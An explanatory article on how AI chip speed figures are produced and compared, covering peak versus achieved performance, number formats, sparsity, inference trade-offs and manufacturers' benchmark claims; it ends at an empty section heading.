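# Estimating AI chip performance from manufacturers' benchmarks

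## Speed figures for AI chips and how they are produced

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The best-known families are NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. AI companies buy them by the hundreds of thousands to train and run models. NVIDIA's H100 cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Buyers therefore care a good deal about a chip's speed, and most public speed figures come from the companies that sell the chips.

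A speed figure for an AI chip is usually a speedup, which is the speed of one system divided by the speed of another on a stated task. The baseline is the older or rival system in the denominator, along with its software and the date of the test. The configuration is everything about the test other than the chip, such as the model, the software and the number of chips running together. A manufacturer that chooses the configuration can raise the speedup without changing the chip.

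In *Which GPU(s) to Get for Deep Learning* (2023), the deep-learning researcher Tim Dettmers wanted to compare three generations of NVIDIA chips, the V100, the A100 and the H100. NVIDIA had tested all three, but with different numbers of GPUs and different batch sizes (the number of examples or requests a chip works on together). By his account, NVIDIA did this wherever it could favour the newest chip. He called the results "partially honest, partially marketing numbers". The tests were real and the newer chips are faster, but readers can't tell at a glance how much of the published speedup comes from the chip and how much from the configuration.

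### What bounds a chip's speed

A neural network consists mostly of large tables of numbers called weights. To run the network, a chip multiplies its input by one table after another. This matrix multiplication takes more computation than any other step, and NVIDIA's data-center chips have special circuits for it, called Tensor Cores. Four quantities limit how quickly a chip, or a group of chips, can run the network: arithmetic rate, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of the links between chips.

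FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures a chip's arithmetic speed, counting each addition or multiplication as one operation. Peak performance is the rate a chip would reach if its arithmetic units were never idle. Achieved performance is the useful work per second measured on a real program. Utilisation is achieved performance divided by peak performance in the same number format, which is the number of bits that encode each number. Epoch AI notes that halving the bits roughly doubles the rate. A chip's peak for 8-bit numbers (FP8) is therefore about twice its peak for 16-bit numbers (FP16), and on recent chips the peak doubles again for 4-bit numbers (FP4). Fewer bits also mean less precision, which some AI models tolerate better than others.

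Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a chip can read from its main memory, where the weights are stored. Dettmers shows why it matters with a simplified example, the multiplication of two 32-by-32 matrices on a GPU of the A100's generation. Fetching the numbers from main memory takes about 200 clock cycles. Moving them through a small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units takes 34 more, and multiplying them takes one cycle on Tensor Cores, the chip's specialized circuits for matrix multiplication. The whole job takes about 235 cycles, compared with 504 without Tensor Cores. Faster Tensor Cores would hardly reduce the total further, because all but one of those 235 cycles are spent moving data.

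Memory capacity determines whether a model fits on a chip and how much room is left for users' data. When a model does not fit, engineers split it across several chips. These chips must constantly exchange partial results, so the bandwidth of the links between them also limits speed.

These quantities grow at different rates from one product to the next, so specifications don't give a single figure for how much faster a new chip is. NVIDIA's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack of 72 linked GPUs. vLLM (2026), the team behind a popular open-source program for running language models, compared its specifications with those of the GB200 NVL72, a rack from the Blackwell generation. Per chip, Vera Rubin has 5 times the FP4 arithmetic throughput, about 2.4 times the memory bandwidth and 1.7 times the link bandwidth.

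### Training, inference and the trade-off between throughput and interactivity

Training sets the network's weights. The chips run a batch of examples through the network, compare the output with the desired one, work out how each weight should change, and repeat this for weeks. Large batches suit the hardware because the chips can read the weights once and use them for many examples. Even so, Dettmers put Tensor Core utilisation at only 45–65% for training models the size of GPT-3.

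Inference is the use of a trained model. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are pieces of text about a word long. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes the two phases of this process. In the first, prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and saves intermediate results in the KV cache. Prefill requires a lot of arithmetic. In the second, decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time. Decode needs little computation per token but a lot of memory bandwidth, because the chip has to read the cache again for every token.

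Suppose a model uses all of its 70 billion weights for every token, at one byte per weight, and runs on a chip with 80 GB of memory, a memory bandwidth of 3,500 GB/s and a peak speed of 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The chip's figures are round numbers close to those of an H100.

- Reading the weights once takes 70 / 3,500 = 0.02 seconds, or 20 milliseconds. A single user therefore gets at most 50 tokens per second.
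- The arithmetic for one token is one multiplication and one addition per weight, 140 billion operations in all. At peak speed that takes 0.07 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units stand idle more than 99% of the time.
- With 32 users in the batch, the same read of the weights yields 32 tokens. Total output rises to nearly 1,600 tokens per second, and each user notices almost nothing.

At first, adding users to a batch barely slows each step, so it makes sense to batch. But every user adds a KV cache, which takes up memory and has to be read at each step. Once the caches fill the 10 GB left over by the weights, a step takes about 23 milliseconds, each user gets about 44 tokens per second, and no more users fit. An operator who wants much faster answers has to spread the weights over more chips, which read their shares in parallel, and each chip then serves fewer users.

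The central trade-off in inference is between throughput and interactivity. Throughput is total output per second, usually measured in tokens per second per chip or per megawatt. Interactivity is the number of tokens per second that each user receives. Raising one lowers the other. Patel and colleagues compare this to choosing between a city bus, which is cheap but slow for each rider, and a race car, which carries one or two people quickly at great expense.

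Speed figures for the same system can vary widely with the number of requests it handles at once. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites two results for Vera Rubin from the same set of tests in November 2026. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced 48,929 tokens per second, about 32 for each user. With five requests, it produced 804 tokens per second, about 161 for each user. Total output was about 61 times higher in the first test, but responses took longer to begin. Nine in ten requests got their first token within 9.2 seconds in the first test and within 0.2 seconds in the second.

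Any comparison of two inference systems therefore has to specify an operating point, the level of interactivity at which they are compared. Patel and colleagues compared the GB200 NVL72, which links 72 chips, with the B200, which links eight chips of the same generation. At 60 tokens per second per user, each chip in the larger system produced nearly three times as many tokens. At 130 tokens per second, the advantage almost disappeared because the batches were small enough for eight linked chips to handle. Someone selling the larger system could truthfully quote only the first figure.

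### Five kinds of published figure

The figures in circulation differ in who produced them and in how much of the configuration a reader can find out.

The peak speed on a data sheet is calculated from the chip's design, without running a program. It is the rate of arithmetic when every arithmetic unit is busy. The data sheet gives the number format and, sometimes only in a footnote, whether the figure assumes structured sparsity. This hardware mode doubles the peak by skipping two of every four values, and it is usable only if the model still works acceptably without them.

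Projections are a manufacturer's estimates for a chip that is not yet running customers' programs. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced at the company's 2024 conference that Blackwell would deliver up to 30 times the inference performance of the H100. Outsiders can't check a projection until they have the hardware, but that doesn't mean it is too high. Patel and colleagues later measured gains of more than 30 times on some settings.

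Manufacturers' own benchmarks measure working chips, but the company controls both sides of the comparison. Koparkar's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (2026), published on NVIDIA's blog, reports that the company measured Vera Rubin at up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of its predecessor, the GB300 NVL72, in a test that replayed the work of coding agents. Readers know only what the company publishes about the configuration. "Up to" indicates that the figure is the best of several, so buyers who would use the system differently should expect less.

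Results under shared rules come mainly from MLPerf, a family of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Manufacturers still test their own systems, but on common tasks. MLPerf Training, for example, measures how fast a system can train a model to a target level of accuracy, so no one can get a faster result by training a less accurate model. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reported gains of up to 2x in training and more than 10x in throughput per watt for agentic inference. Common rules still leave room for special preparation. In *About InferenceX*, SemiAnalysis complains that participants in static benchmarks often submit software built for the test, so the results reveal little about performance in real use.

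SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, offers a free third-party benchmark, InferenceX, as an alternative to manufacturers' own measurements. Its code is open, so anyone can look up the settings, and the firm repeats the tests as software improves. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduces the latest version, which covers long sessions of coding agents. The tests are not fully independent, since NVIDIA supplied access to the machines for the February 2026 round, and engineers from NVIDIA and AMD helped tune the configurations for their own chips. This tuning is defensible because a badly tuned chip would also give a misleading result, but it means the figures show how each system performs with its maker's help.

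For Vera Rubin alone, the published speedups run from under 4 to 30:

| Speedup | What it compares | Baseline | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | Peak FP4 operations per second, per chip | GB200 NVL72 | Data sheets, as listed by vLLM |
| Up to 30x | Throughput per megawatt on agentic work | GB300 NVL72 | NVIDIA's own benchmark, in Koparkar |
| Up to 3.7x | Throughput on a model for images and text | GB300 NVL72 | MLPerf, as reported by vLLM |
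| 7.8x | Throughput per chip on AgentX at matched interactivity | GB200 NVL72 | SemiAnalysis's benchmark, as reported by vLLM |

All four figures can be correct, since they differ in task, baseline and unit. The last row is hard to classify because the benchmark is a third party's, but NVIDIA co-wrote the post that reports the result.

### Who relies on these figures

Large buyers are in the best position to judge a chip's speed, because a company that spends billions on chips can borrow a system and try its own programs on it. Large customers such as Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI also back InferenceX. Smaller buyers mostly have to rely on figures that others publish.

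Data sheets have legal force for export-control officials. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets out the American rule, which defines total processing performance (TPP) as peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit width of the number format. A chip with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores 4,800, as does one with 300 trillion 16-bit operations, and 4,800 is the main threshold for control. The calculation excludes sparsity and uses "the highest value the manufacturer claims" in its printed material as the peak. Manufacturers therefore have a reason not to exaggerate, because a higher claim can lose them an export market.

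It could also tempt a manufacturer to understate a chip's performance. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the American agency in charge, opened the way for case-by-case approval of sales to China of NVIDIA's H200 and comparable chips, on condition that independent testing in the United States verifies their specifications. *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026), a summary by the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, gives the limits as a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

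Forecasters of AI compute depend most heavily on manufacturers' figures. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates the world's computing capacity by multiplying the estimated number of chips sold of each type by that type's highest rated speed for 8-bit numbers. It expresses the result as an equivalent number of H100s. The rated speed is sometimes uncertain. Published figures for Huawei's Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The researchers found no published 8-bit figure for its successor, the 910C, so they assumed it was about double the 16-bit figure.

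Measured speeds would be better, but for most chips nobody has published comparable ones. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a database of more than 180 accelerators. In February 2026, InferenceX covered six NVIDIA models and AMD's recent ones. It did not yet cover Amazon's Trainium3, launched the previous December, which Patel and colleagues promised to add later in 2026. For chips that have only been announced, the only available figures are the manufacturer's specifications and projections, and a forecast that looks a few years ahead covers mostly such chips.

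The choice of published figure also changes estimates of capacity growth. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an index for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. By that index, the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, 2026), while capacity in 8-bit operations per second grew 2.6-fold.

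## Peak speed on the data sheet and the speed programs reach

A chip's peak speed is the number of arithmetic units it has, multiplied by the number of operations each unit completes per clock cycle and the number of clock cycles per second. Each number format has its own peak, so the announced figure depends partly on which format the manufacturer picks.

### Computing a peak

AMD launched its current top chip, the MI455X, in July 2026. AMD's white paper lists 256 units and a maximum clock of 2.4 GHz, or 2.4 billion cycles per second. *AMD's Instinct MI455X* (2026), an analysis of the chip's design by Chips and Cheese, gives the remaining number, which is up to 65,536 operations per unit per cycle on 4-bit numbers.

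256 × 65,536 × 2.4 billion = 40.3 million billion operations per second

AMD lists 40.26 petaflops (PF) for each chip in its Helios rack. One petaflop is 1,000 trillion operations per second. The rack holds 72 of these chips, for a total of about 2,900 PF, which matches the 2.9 exaflops that AMD advertises for the rack.

The 65,536 figure counts multiplying a pair of numbers and adding the result to a running total as two operations, which is the manufacturers' convention. Each unit has four matrix circuits, and each circuit handles 8,192 pairs per cycle. That makes 32,768 pairs, or 65,536 operations. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that some writers count the two steps as one operation, so comparisons between figures counted in different ways are off by a factor of two. NVIDIA counts operations the same way as AMD. Modal, a cloud-computing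 company, calculates the H100's peak for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic from 132 processors with 128 cores each, two operations per core per cycle and a clock of 1.98 GHz. Its result, 66.9 trillion operations per second, matches NVIDIA's own figure.

### Choices that raise the figure

The number format makes the largest difference. The table compares the MI455X with its predecessor, the MI355X, using the peaks without sparsity from AMD's MI355X brochure.

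| Number format | Operations per cycle per unit, MI455X | Peak, MI455X | Peak, MI355X | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit (FP4) | 65,536 | 40.26 PF | 10.07 PF | 4x |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 32,768 | 20.13 PF | 5.03 PF | 4x |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 8,192 | 5.03 PF | 2.52 PF | 2x |
| 32-bit (FP32) | 512 | 0.315 PF | 0.157 PF | 2x |

The MI455X's 4-bit peak is 128 times its 32-bit peak. AMD's white paper states that the chip's headline gain of 4x over the MI355X applies only to 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. For training in 16-bit numbers, the gain is 2x. Both chips have 256 units, and the MI355X's peaks imply the same 2.4 GHz clock, so the gain comes entirely from more operations per cycle.

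Structured sparsity, which skips two of every four values, doubles the peak speed listed for a number format. AMD's brochure lists a second set of peaks for the MI355X with sparsity, each exactly twice the figure without it. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a conference talk by NVIDIA's chief scientist, gives the H100's peak in 8-bit numbers as 2 PF without sparsity and 4 PF with it. The higher figure assumes that every multiplication can use sparsity.

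NVIDIA introduced this feature for weights in 2020 with its Ampere generation, which includes the A100. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) say in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, an analysis SemiAnalysis published in July, that nobody used it because developers would have had to remove half of a model's weights and then retrain it. They offer no survey to support this sweeping claim, but their reason is convincing, because retraining a large model is expensive and the feature at most doubles arithmetic speed.

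Rubin, NVIDIA's newest chip generation, applies the same pattern to activations, the intermediate values that a network computes as it runs. This needs no retraining. In attention, the step in which a language model scores how relevant earlier tokens are to the current one, the chip computes all the scores, keeps two of every four and uses only those for the rest of the step. Ibarra and colleagues point out that NVIDIA has published no accuracy data for this and that discarding half the scores may well reduce accuracy. Early Rubin results from the cloud company CoreWeave do not appear to use the feature. Until someone measures the loss in accuracy, buyers have little reason to include the doubled speed in their estimates.

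Even NVIDIA's figures for one chip can differ by this factor of two. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Dally (2024) lists the B200, a Blackwell chip, at 20 PF in 4-bit numbers, including sparsity. NVIDIA's later article *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference* calls Rubin's 50 PF a fivefold leap over Blackwell, which implies 10 PF for Blackwell. Dividing Rubin's 50 PF by the earlier 20 PF gives a gain of 2.5x. The same article also lists a separate 4-bit peak of 35 PF for training on Rubin, which is a gain of 3.5x over Blackwell's 10 PF.

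Manufacturers compute peak speed at the highest clock the chip can reach. But a chip draws the most power when all its matrix circuits are busy, and it slows its clock when it reaches its power limit, so it may not be able to hold the highest clock under full load. If the MI455X had to slow to 1.9 GHz under full load (an invented figure), its ceiling would be 31.9 PF instead of 40.3. AMD's *System Speed-of-Light*, part of the manual for its performance-measuring software, cautions that theoretical maximums computed at the top clock "may not be realistic for all workloads".

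Finally, a manufacturer decides what to count as one chip or one system. The B200 consists of two dies (pieces of silicon), each about as large as a factory can make, and NVIDIA sells the pair as one GPU. The differences are much bigger between systems. Tom's Hardware's *Google deploys new Axion CPUs and seventh gen Ironwood TPU* compares a pod of Google's Ironwood chips, at 42.5 exaflops in 8-bit numbers, with NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 rack, at 0.36. The pod is 118 times faster because it has 9,216 chips and the rack has 72. Per chip, NVIDIA's is about 8% faster. The size of the pod does matter for a job that needs thousands of closely linked chips.

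### NVIDIA's thousandfold chart

Dally's 2023 talk included a chart titled "Single-Chip Inference Performance - 1000X in 10 years". It starts with the K20X of 2012, at 3.94 trillion operations per second, and ends with the H100, at 4,000 trillion. The vertical axis is labeled as 8-bit operations, but the K20X's figure is for 32-bit numbers and the H100's is for 8-bit numbers with sparsity. All the points are peak speeds, but Merritt's article on NVIDIA's blog, *Heeding Huang's Law*, presented the chart as a 1,000x improvement in "single GPU performance on AI inference".

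Dally was open about where the gain came from. He split it into four factors:

- Simpler number formats contributed about 16x.
- More complex instructions contributed about 12.5x. Fetching and decoding an instruction takes about 20 times as much energy as one 16-bit multiply-add. An instruction that starts a whole block of matrix multiplication spreads this cost over many operations, and the overhead falls to about a fifth of the energy of the arithmetic.
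- Better manufacturing, from 28-nanometre to 5-nanometre processes, contributed about 2.5x.
- Sparsity contributed about 2x.

Together these make 1,000. The published peaks allow several comparisons in a single format:

| Older chip | Formats compared | Older peak (trillion/s) | H100 peak (trillion/s) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X (2012) | 32-bit against 8-bit with sparsity, as in the chart | 3.94 | 4,000 | 1,015x |
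| K20X (2012) | 32-bit against 8-bit without sparsity | 3.94 | 2,000 | 508x |
| K20X (2012) | 32-bit for both | 3.94 | 66.9 | 17x |
| P100 (2016) | 16-bit for both | 21.2 | 1,000 | 47x |
| V100 (2017) | 16-bit for both | 125 | 1,000 | 8x |

The thousandfold gain therefore consists of 17x in 32-bit arithmetic, about 30x from moving to 8-bit numbers and the matrix circuits built for them, and 2x from sparsity. The 17x is consistent with Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), which found that the peak 32-bit speed of AI chips had doubled every 2.3 years, or about 20x in a decade. But the 17x casts some doubt on Dally's split, because narrower numbers, matrix instructions and sparsity can't explain a gain in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and the only other factor on the list is the 2.5x from manufacturing.

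The right figure depends on what one wants to know. The 17x figure understates the H100's improvement, because few AI developers still do most of their work in full 32-bit arithmetic and NVIDIA devoted much of the chip to circuits for narrower formats. Someone whose model once needed 32 bits and now runs equally well on 8 has gained about 500x in arithmetic speed. Counting the last doubling is much harder to justify if Ibarra and colleagues are right that nobody used it. None of these ratios describes the speed of a program limited by memory bandwidth, which Epoch AI estimates doubled only about every four years.

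By November 2024 Dally had extended the chart to the B200 and changed the title to "5000X in 12 years". The B200's peak is 20,000 trillion operations per second, 5x the H100's. The B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers and the H100 figure is for 8-bit numbers. The B200 also has two dies instead of one, which Dally's updated list of factors includes as "Die Size 2x". In 8-bit numbers with sparsity, the B200's peak is 10 PF and the H100's is 4 PF, a gain of 2.5x per GPU, or 1.25x per die.

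### Google's Ironwood and the El Capitan supercomputer

In April 2025 Google announced Ironwood, the seventh generation of its TPU. Google's *Ironwood* (2025) gave the speed of a 9,216-chip pod as 42.5 exaflops, more than 24 times the 1.7 exaflops of El Capitan, then the world's largest supercomputer.

Google compared its 42.5 exaflops with the El Capitan supercomputer's 1.742. Data Center Dynamics' *Google unveils seventh generation TPU Ironwood* noted that the first figure is for 8-bit numbers and the second for 64-bit numbers, which scientists need for physical simulations. Google mentioned the 8-bit format in its chart captions, but not in the sentence with the comparison. The first figure is also a peak, while the second is the result of running Linpack, a standard test that solves a large system of equations.

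El Capitan can also do 8-bit arithmetic. It has 43,808 AMD MI300A chips, according to ITdaily's *How Google Lies About the Power of Its Latest Chips*. AMD lists each chip at 1.96 PF in 8-bit numbers and 0.98 PF in 16-bit numbers, both without sparsity. The table takes Ironwood's 16-bit peak from The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* (2025).

| Comparison | Ironwood pod (exaflops) | El Capitan (exaflops) | Faster system |
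|---|---|---|---|
| Google's: 8-bit peak against 64-bit test result | 42.5 | 1.7 | Ironwood, by 24x |
| 8-bit peak for both | 42.5 | 85.9 | El Capitan, by 2.0x |
| 16-bit peak for both | 21.3 | 43.0 | El Capitan, by 2.0x |

TechRadar's *Google says that its AI behemoth is 24x faster* quotes the analyst Prickett Morgan, who arrived at 87.4 exaflops and a ratio of 2.05 for El Capitan. The small difference would follow from assuming slightly more chips. Using AMD's sparse peak of 3.92 PF per chip would increase El Capitan's lead to 4x, a figure about as informative as Google's.

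The two systems can't be compared at 64-bit precision because Google's announcement gives no 64-bit figure for Ironwood. ITdaily expects that the chip would do poorly on Linpack. Google could still have fairly claimed that Ironwood is faster per chip, since its 4.6 PF is 2.4 times the MI300A's 1.96 PF. El Capitan has the higher total only because it has almost five times as many chips.

### From peak to achieved performance

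Utilisation is the ratio of achieved to peak performance, and both figures can be chosen in more than one way. For example, AMD's data sheet gives the MI300A two 64-bit peaks, 61.3 trillion operations per second for its general-purpose circuits and 122.6 trillion for its matrix circuits. El Capitan has 43,808 of these chips, so its peak is either 2.7 or 5.4 exaflops, and its utilisation on the same Linpack run is either 65% or 32%.

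For training, engineers usually report model FLOP utilisation (MFU). It counts only the operations that the model's mathematics requires. A training step needs about six operations per weight for each token: two to compute the output and four to work out how the weights should change. So, leaving aside the smaller cost of attention,

MFU = (6 × weights × tokens per second) / (number of chips × peak per chip)

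Suppose 1,000 chips, each with a 16-bit peak of 1,000 trillion operations per second, train a model with 70 billion weights at 1 million tokens per second. Training at that speed takes 6 × 70 billion × 1 million = 420,000 trillion operations per second, and the chips' combined peak is 1,000,000 trillion, so the MFU is 42%. Dividing by the peak with sparsity instead gives 21%.

The numerator also depends on which operations are counted. To save memory, engineers often discard intermediate results and compute them again when they need them. If they repeat the whole forward computation, the chips do eight operations per weight instead of six, and counting all of them gives a utilization of 56%. The MFU stays at 42% because it excludes the repeated work, which doesn't train the model any faster. MFU is therefore better for measuring progress on a training run, though the higher figure more accurately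 reflects how busy the chips are.

Part of the gap between MFU and 100% is outside the training program's control. Even a program that only multiplies large matrices falls short of the peak, because of the clock problem and imperfect software. AMD measures this ceiling and publishes it as "max-achievable FLOPs". Evan Masters describes the method on AMD's engineering blog (*Posts by Evan Masters*). Engineers try a range of matrix sizes and report the highest speed the chip can sustain. AMD published results for the MI300X and MI325X in February 2025, along with the clock speeds the chips held during the tests. According to AMD, the gap between peak and max-achievable speed has widened on modern machine-learning hardware.

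Max-achievable speed is still a best case, because the testers choose the fastest matrix size after seeing the results. In October 2026 AMD added "typical attained FLOPs", for which engineers choose a representative set of matrix sizes before they test. The new measure is closer to what a buyer should expect, as long as those sizes are similar to the ones the buyer's own models use.

The gap between peak and achieved speed can be large enough to change how chips rank. AMD (2024) gave the MI300X a 16-bit peak of 1,307 trillion operations per second, about a third more than the H100's 990. After five months of tests, Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*, concluded that the MI300X's specifications did not represent the performance a buyer could expect. The finding is dated, as AMD has since replaced the chip and much of the software, but it shows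 why a one-third lead in peak speed is weak evidence that a chip is faster.

Software can also raise a chip's achieved performance long after its peak is fixed. Dally's 2023 slides include MLPerf Training results in which the A100 became up to 2.5 times faster in two and a half years through software alone. Its peak did not change, so on the task with the largest gain, its utilisation started at 40% of the later level. Utilisation figures, like speedups, therefore need a date.

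The usual general range is also old. In 2023, drawing on 2022 work, Epoch AI put utilisation in AI training at 20–70%, depending on the model's size and how engineers split it across chips. Dettmers's 45–65% for models the size of GPT-3 falls within that range. Both estimates predate training in 4-bit numbers and racks of 72 linked GPUs, so they are a poor guide to the largest runs of 2025 and 2026. A forecaster who multiplies a new chip's 4-bit peak by an old utilisation of 40% is applying a ratio based on older hardware and number formats.

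### What a peak is good for

Manufacturers can reasonably defend peak figures. A peak has an exact definition, anyone can check the multiplication, and no program can exceed it in the stated format. Independent researchers use peaks for the same reasons. Epoch AI called them a useful upper bound and a standard basis for comparing chips. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) plots announced peaks against power consumption for accelerators that range from tiny speech-recognition chips to data-center systems. It marks the number format of every point, which Dally's chart and Google's sentence left out.

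Narrow formats also bring real gains when accuracy holds, and NVIDIA has better evidence for this than for the gains from sparsity. On Blackwell Ultra, the chip in the GB300, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, has a peak of 15 PF without sparsity, three times the 8-bit peak. In MLPerf Training, where the model has to reach a set quality, NVIDIA used NVFP4 on 512 of these chips to train the language model Llama 3.1 405B in 64.6 minutes. In the previous round, training it on 512 Blackwell chips with 8-bit numbers took 1.9 times as long.

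The peak rose 3x between the two runs, from about 5 to 15 PF per chip, but the speed rose only 1.9x. Utilisation, measured against the peak of each run's main format, therefore fell by more than a third. If the 8-bit run had reached 40%, the 4-bit run would have reached about 25%. Some of that drop may have occurred because engineers kept certain steps in wider formats to protect accuracy, and later software may recover part of it. For now, a buyer gets 1.9x the speed on this task from the new format and the newer chip's other improvements combined.

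## What a fair comparison of two chips holds fixed

NVIDIA's 1.9x gain in training Llama 3.1 405B came from changing the chip and the number format together. "Speedup" can mean either this combined gain or the gain from the chip alone. The combined gain is the relevant figure for a company that just wants its model sooner, but a chip designer who wants to know how much the new chip contributes needs both chips tested in the same format.

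### Three quantities called speedup

In the formulas below, T is the throughput of a chip in a given configuration.

The same-settings speedup compares two chips that run an identical configuration, c:

same-settings speedup = T(new chip, c) / T(old chip, c)

A comparison that holds everything but the chip fixed measures how much faster the new chip does the same work. Chip designers need this figure, and so does anyone who plans to replace the chip and change nothing else.

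For the best-settings speedup, engineers tune each chip separately:

best-settings speedup = highest T(new chip) / highest T(old chip)

A competent operator gets this gain when no user is waiting for a quick answer, for example when a company summarizes millions of documents overnight.

The same-service speedup also allows separate tuning, but it counts only configurations that give users the same thing, meaning the same model with at least a set accuracy and a set interactivity:

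same-service speedup = highest T(new chip) at that service / highest T(old chip) at that service

Comparing two chips on the same service shows a company how many fewer chips it needs for its existing customers. In training, the equivalent of a service is a model of a given quality, so MLPerf Training measures how long each run takes to reach a target accuracy. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (Coleman, Kang and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes optimizations that perform the same operations faster, such as a higher clock speed, from those that change the training procedure, such as reduced precision. Throughput is enough to judge a higher clock speed but not reduced precision, which may produce a worse model.

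All three quantities leave room for choice. The same-settings speedup depends on the configuration tested, and no configuration is neutral. With one user, for instance, a chip with four times the arithmetic speed and the same memory bandwidth would show almost no gain. Sometimes the two chips have no suitable configuration in common, as when only the newer one has 4-bit circuits. The best-settings speedup depends on how hard engineers worked on each side. The same-service speedup depends on the operating point. For example, the GB200 NVL72's advantage over the B200 almost disappears at high interactivity.

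### A chip with twice the memory

The earlier inference example used an 80 GB chip holding 70 GB of weights. A hypothetical successor is identical except that it has 160 GB of memory. We assume each user's KV cache takes 0.5 GB.

With its memory full, the old chip serves 20 users at about 44 tokens per second each. The new chip has 90 GB left over for caches, enough for 180 users. A step then takes 45.7 milliseconds, so each user gets about 22 tokens per second, but the chip serves nine times as many users. The arithmetic for 180 users takes only about 13 milliseconds per step at a peak of 2,000 trillion operations per second, so it is not the bottleneck.

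| Comparison | Old chip (tokens/s) | New chip (tokens/s) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same settings, 20 users | 875 | 875 | 1.0x |
| Best settings | 875 | 3,938 | 4.5x |
| Same service, at least 45 tokens/s per user | Same as new chip | Same as old chip | 1.0x |
| Same service, at least 40 tokens/s per user | 875 | 1,400 | 1.6x |
| Same service, at least 30 tokens/s per user | 875 | 2,794 | 3.2x |
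| Same service, at least 20 tokens/s per user | 875 | 3,938 | 4.5x |

With the same settings, the new chip's extra memory goes unused and the chip shows no gain. An operator whose users accept slower output could still use that memory to replace nine old chips with two new ones, but an operator who promises 45 tokens per second would waste money on it.

Dettmers preferred equal batch sizes for comparing GPU architectures, but he conceded that larger batches on the A100 and H100 are arguably fair because those GPUs have more memory. His preference is justified because he wanted to estimate the speed of one GPU of each architecture and extend the estimate to the others, including gaming cards. Memory capacity varies within an architecture, so a gain that comes from the A100's large memory would not carry over to a gaming card with far less.

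For someone buying the A100 itself, I think the concession is stronger than the preference, because the buyer pays for the memory and will use it. Bigger batches are also a normal way to use a new chip. Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, count them among the simplest ways to benefit from next-generation hardware.

In training, though, chips using different batch sizes should be compared on how long they take to reach the same result. Stanford DAWN's *Deep Learning Pitfalls Encountered while Developing DAWNBench* (2018) warns that larger batches can keep a model from reaching a good result, or make it take longer. A chip that processes 30% more examples per second but needs 30% more examples to train the model takes just as long. This problem hardly arises in inference, where a larger batch mainly affects how long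 each user waits.

NVIDIA's use of different numbers of GPUs is harder to defend than its use of different batch sizes. The new chip's extra memory allows larger batches, but NVIDIA chose how many GPUs to test and could have run either generation alone or in groups of eight.

### One factor for each setting

A published speedup is easier to correct when it is written as a product:

published speedup = chip's own effect × batch size × number of chips × links × number format × software version × model × sequence length × power accounting

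The chip's own effect is the speedup when both chips run with the same settings, in a configuration that matters to the reader. Each remaining factor is the amount that multiplies the speedup when one setting changes from the reader's configuration to that of the published test. A factor of 1 means the setting made no difference.

- Batch size: a larger batch on the new chip alone raises its throughput.
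- Number of chips: chips that work together lose time exchanging results, so output per chip usually falls as the group grows.
- Links: faster links reduce this loss. They improve the system, but they do nothing for a model that runs on a single chip.
- Number format: narrower numbers speed up arithmetic and take up less memory.
- Software version: if the tester runs the old chip with the software from its launch, the speedup includes years of programmers' work. Software alone made the A100 up to 2.5 times faster on one task.
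- Model: both chips usually run the same model, so the test looks even. But a tester can pick a model that just fits in the new chip's memory and has to be split across two of the old ones.
- Sequence length: long prompts need a lot of arithmetic and long answers need a lot of memory bandwidth, so the ratio rises with whichever one the new chip improved more.
- Power accounting: throughput per megawatt depends on how much power the tester assigns to each chip.

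The power factor for NVIDIA's two Blackwell racks can be calculated from SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72* and *GB300 NVL72*, which list throughput per chip and per megawatt. Dividing the per-chip figure by the per-megawatt figure gives about 1.87 kilowatts for each GB200 chip and 2.12 for each GB300 chip, which presumably includes a share of the power for the rack and cooling. The power factor for a GB300 measured against a GB200 is therefore 1.87 / 2.12 = 0.88. A GB300 that did twice the work of a GB200 per chip would do 1.76 times the work per megawatt.

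Multiplying correction factors gives an exact result if engineers change one setting at a time and measure each change against the previous setup. People who correct a published figure rarely have such a series of tests, so they multiply a batch-size factor from one experiment by a number-format factor from another.

### When separate corrections don't multiply

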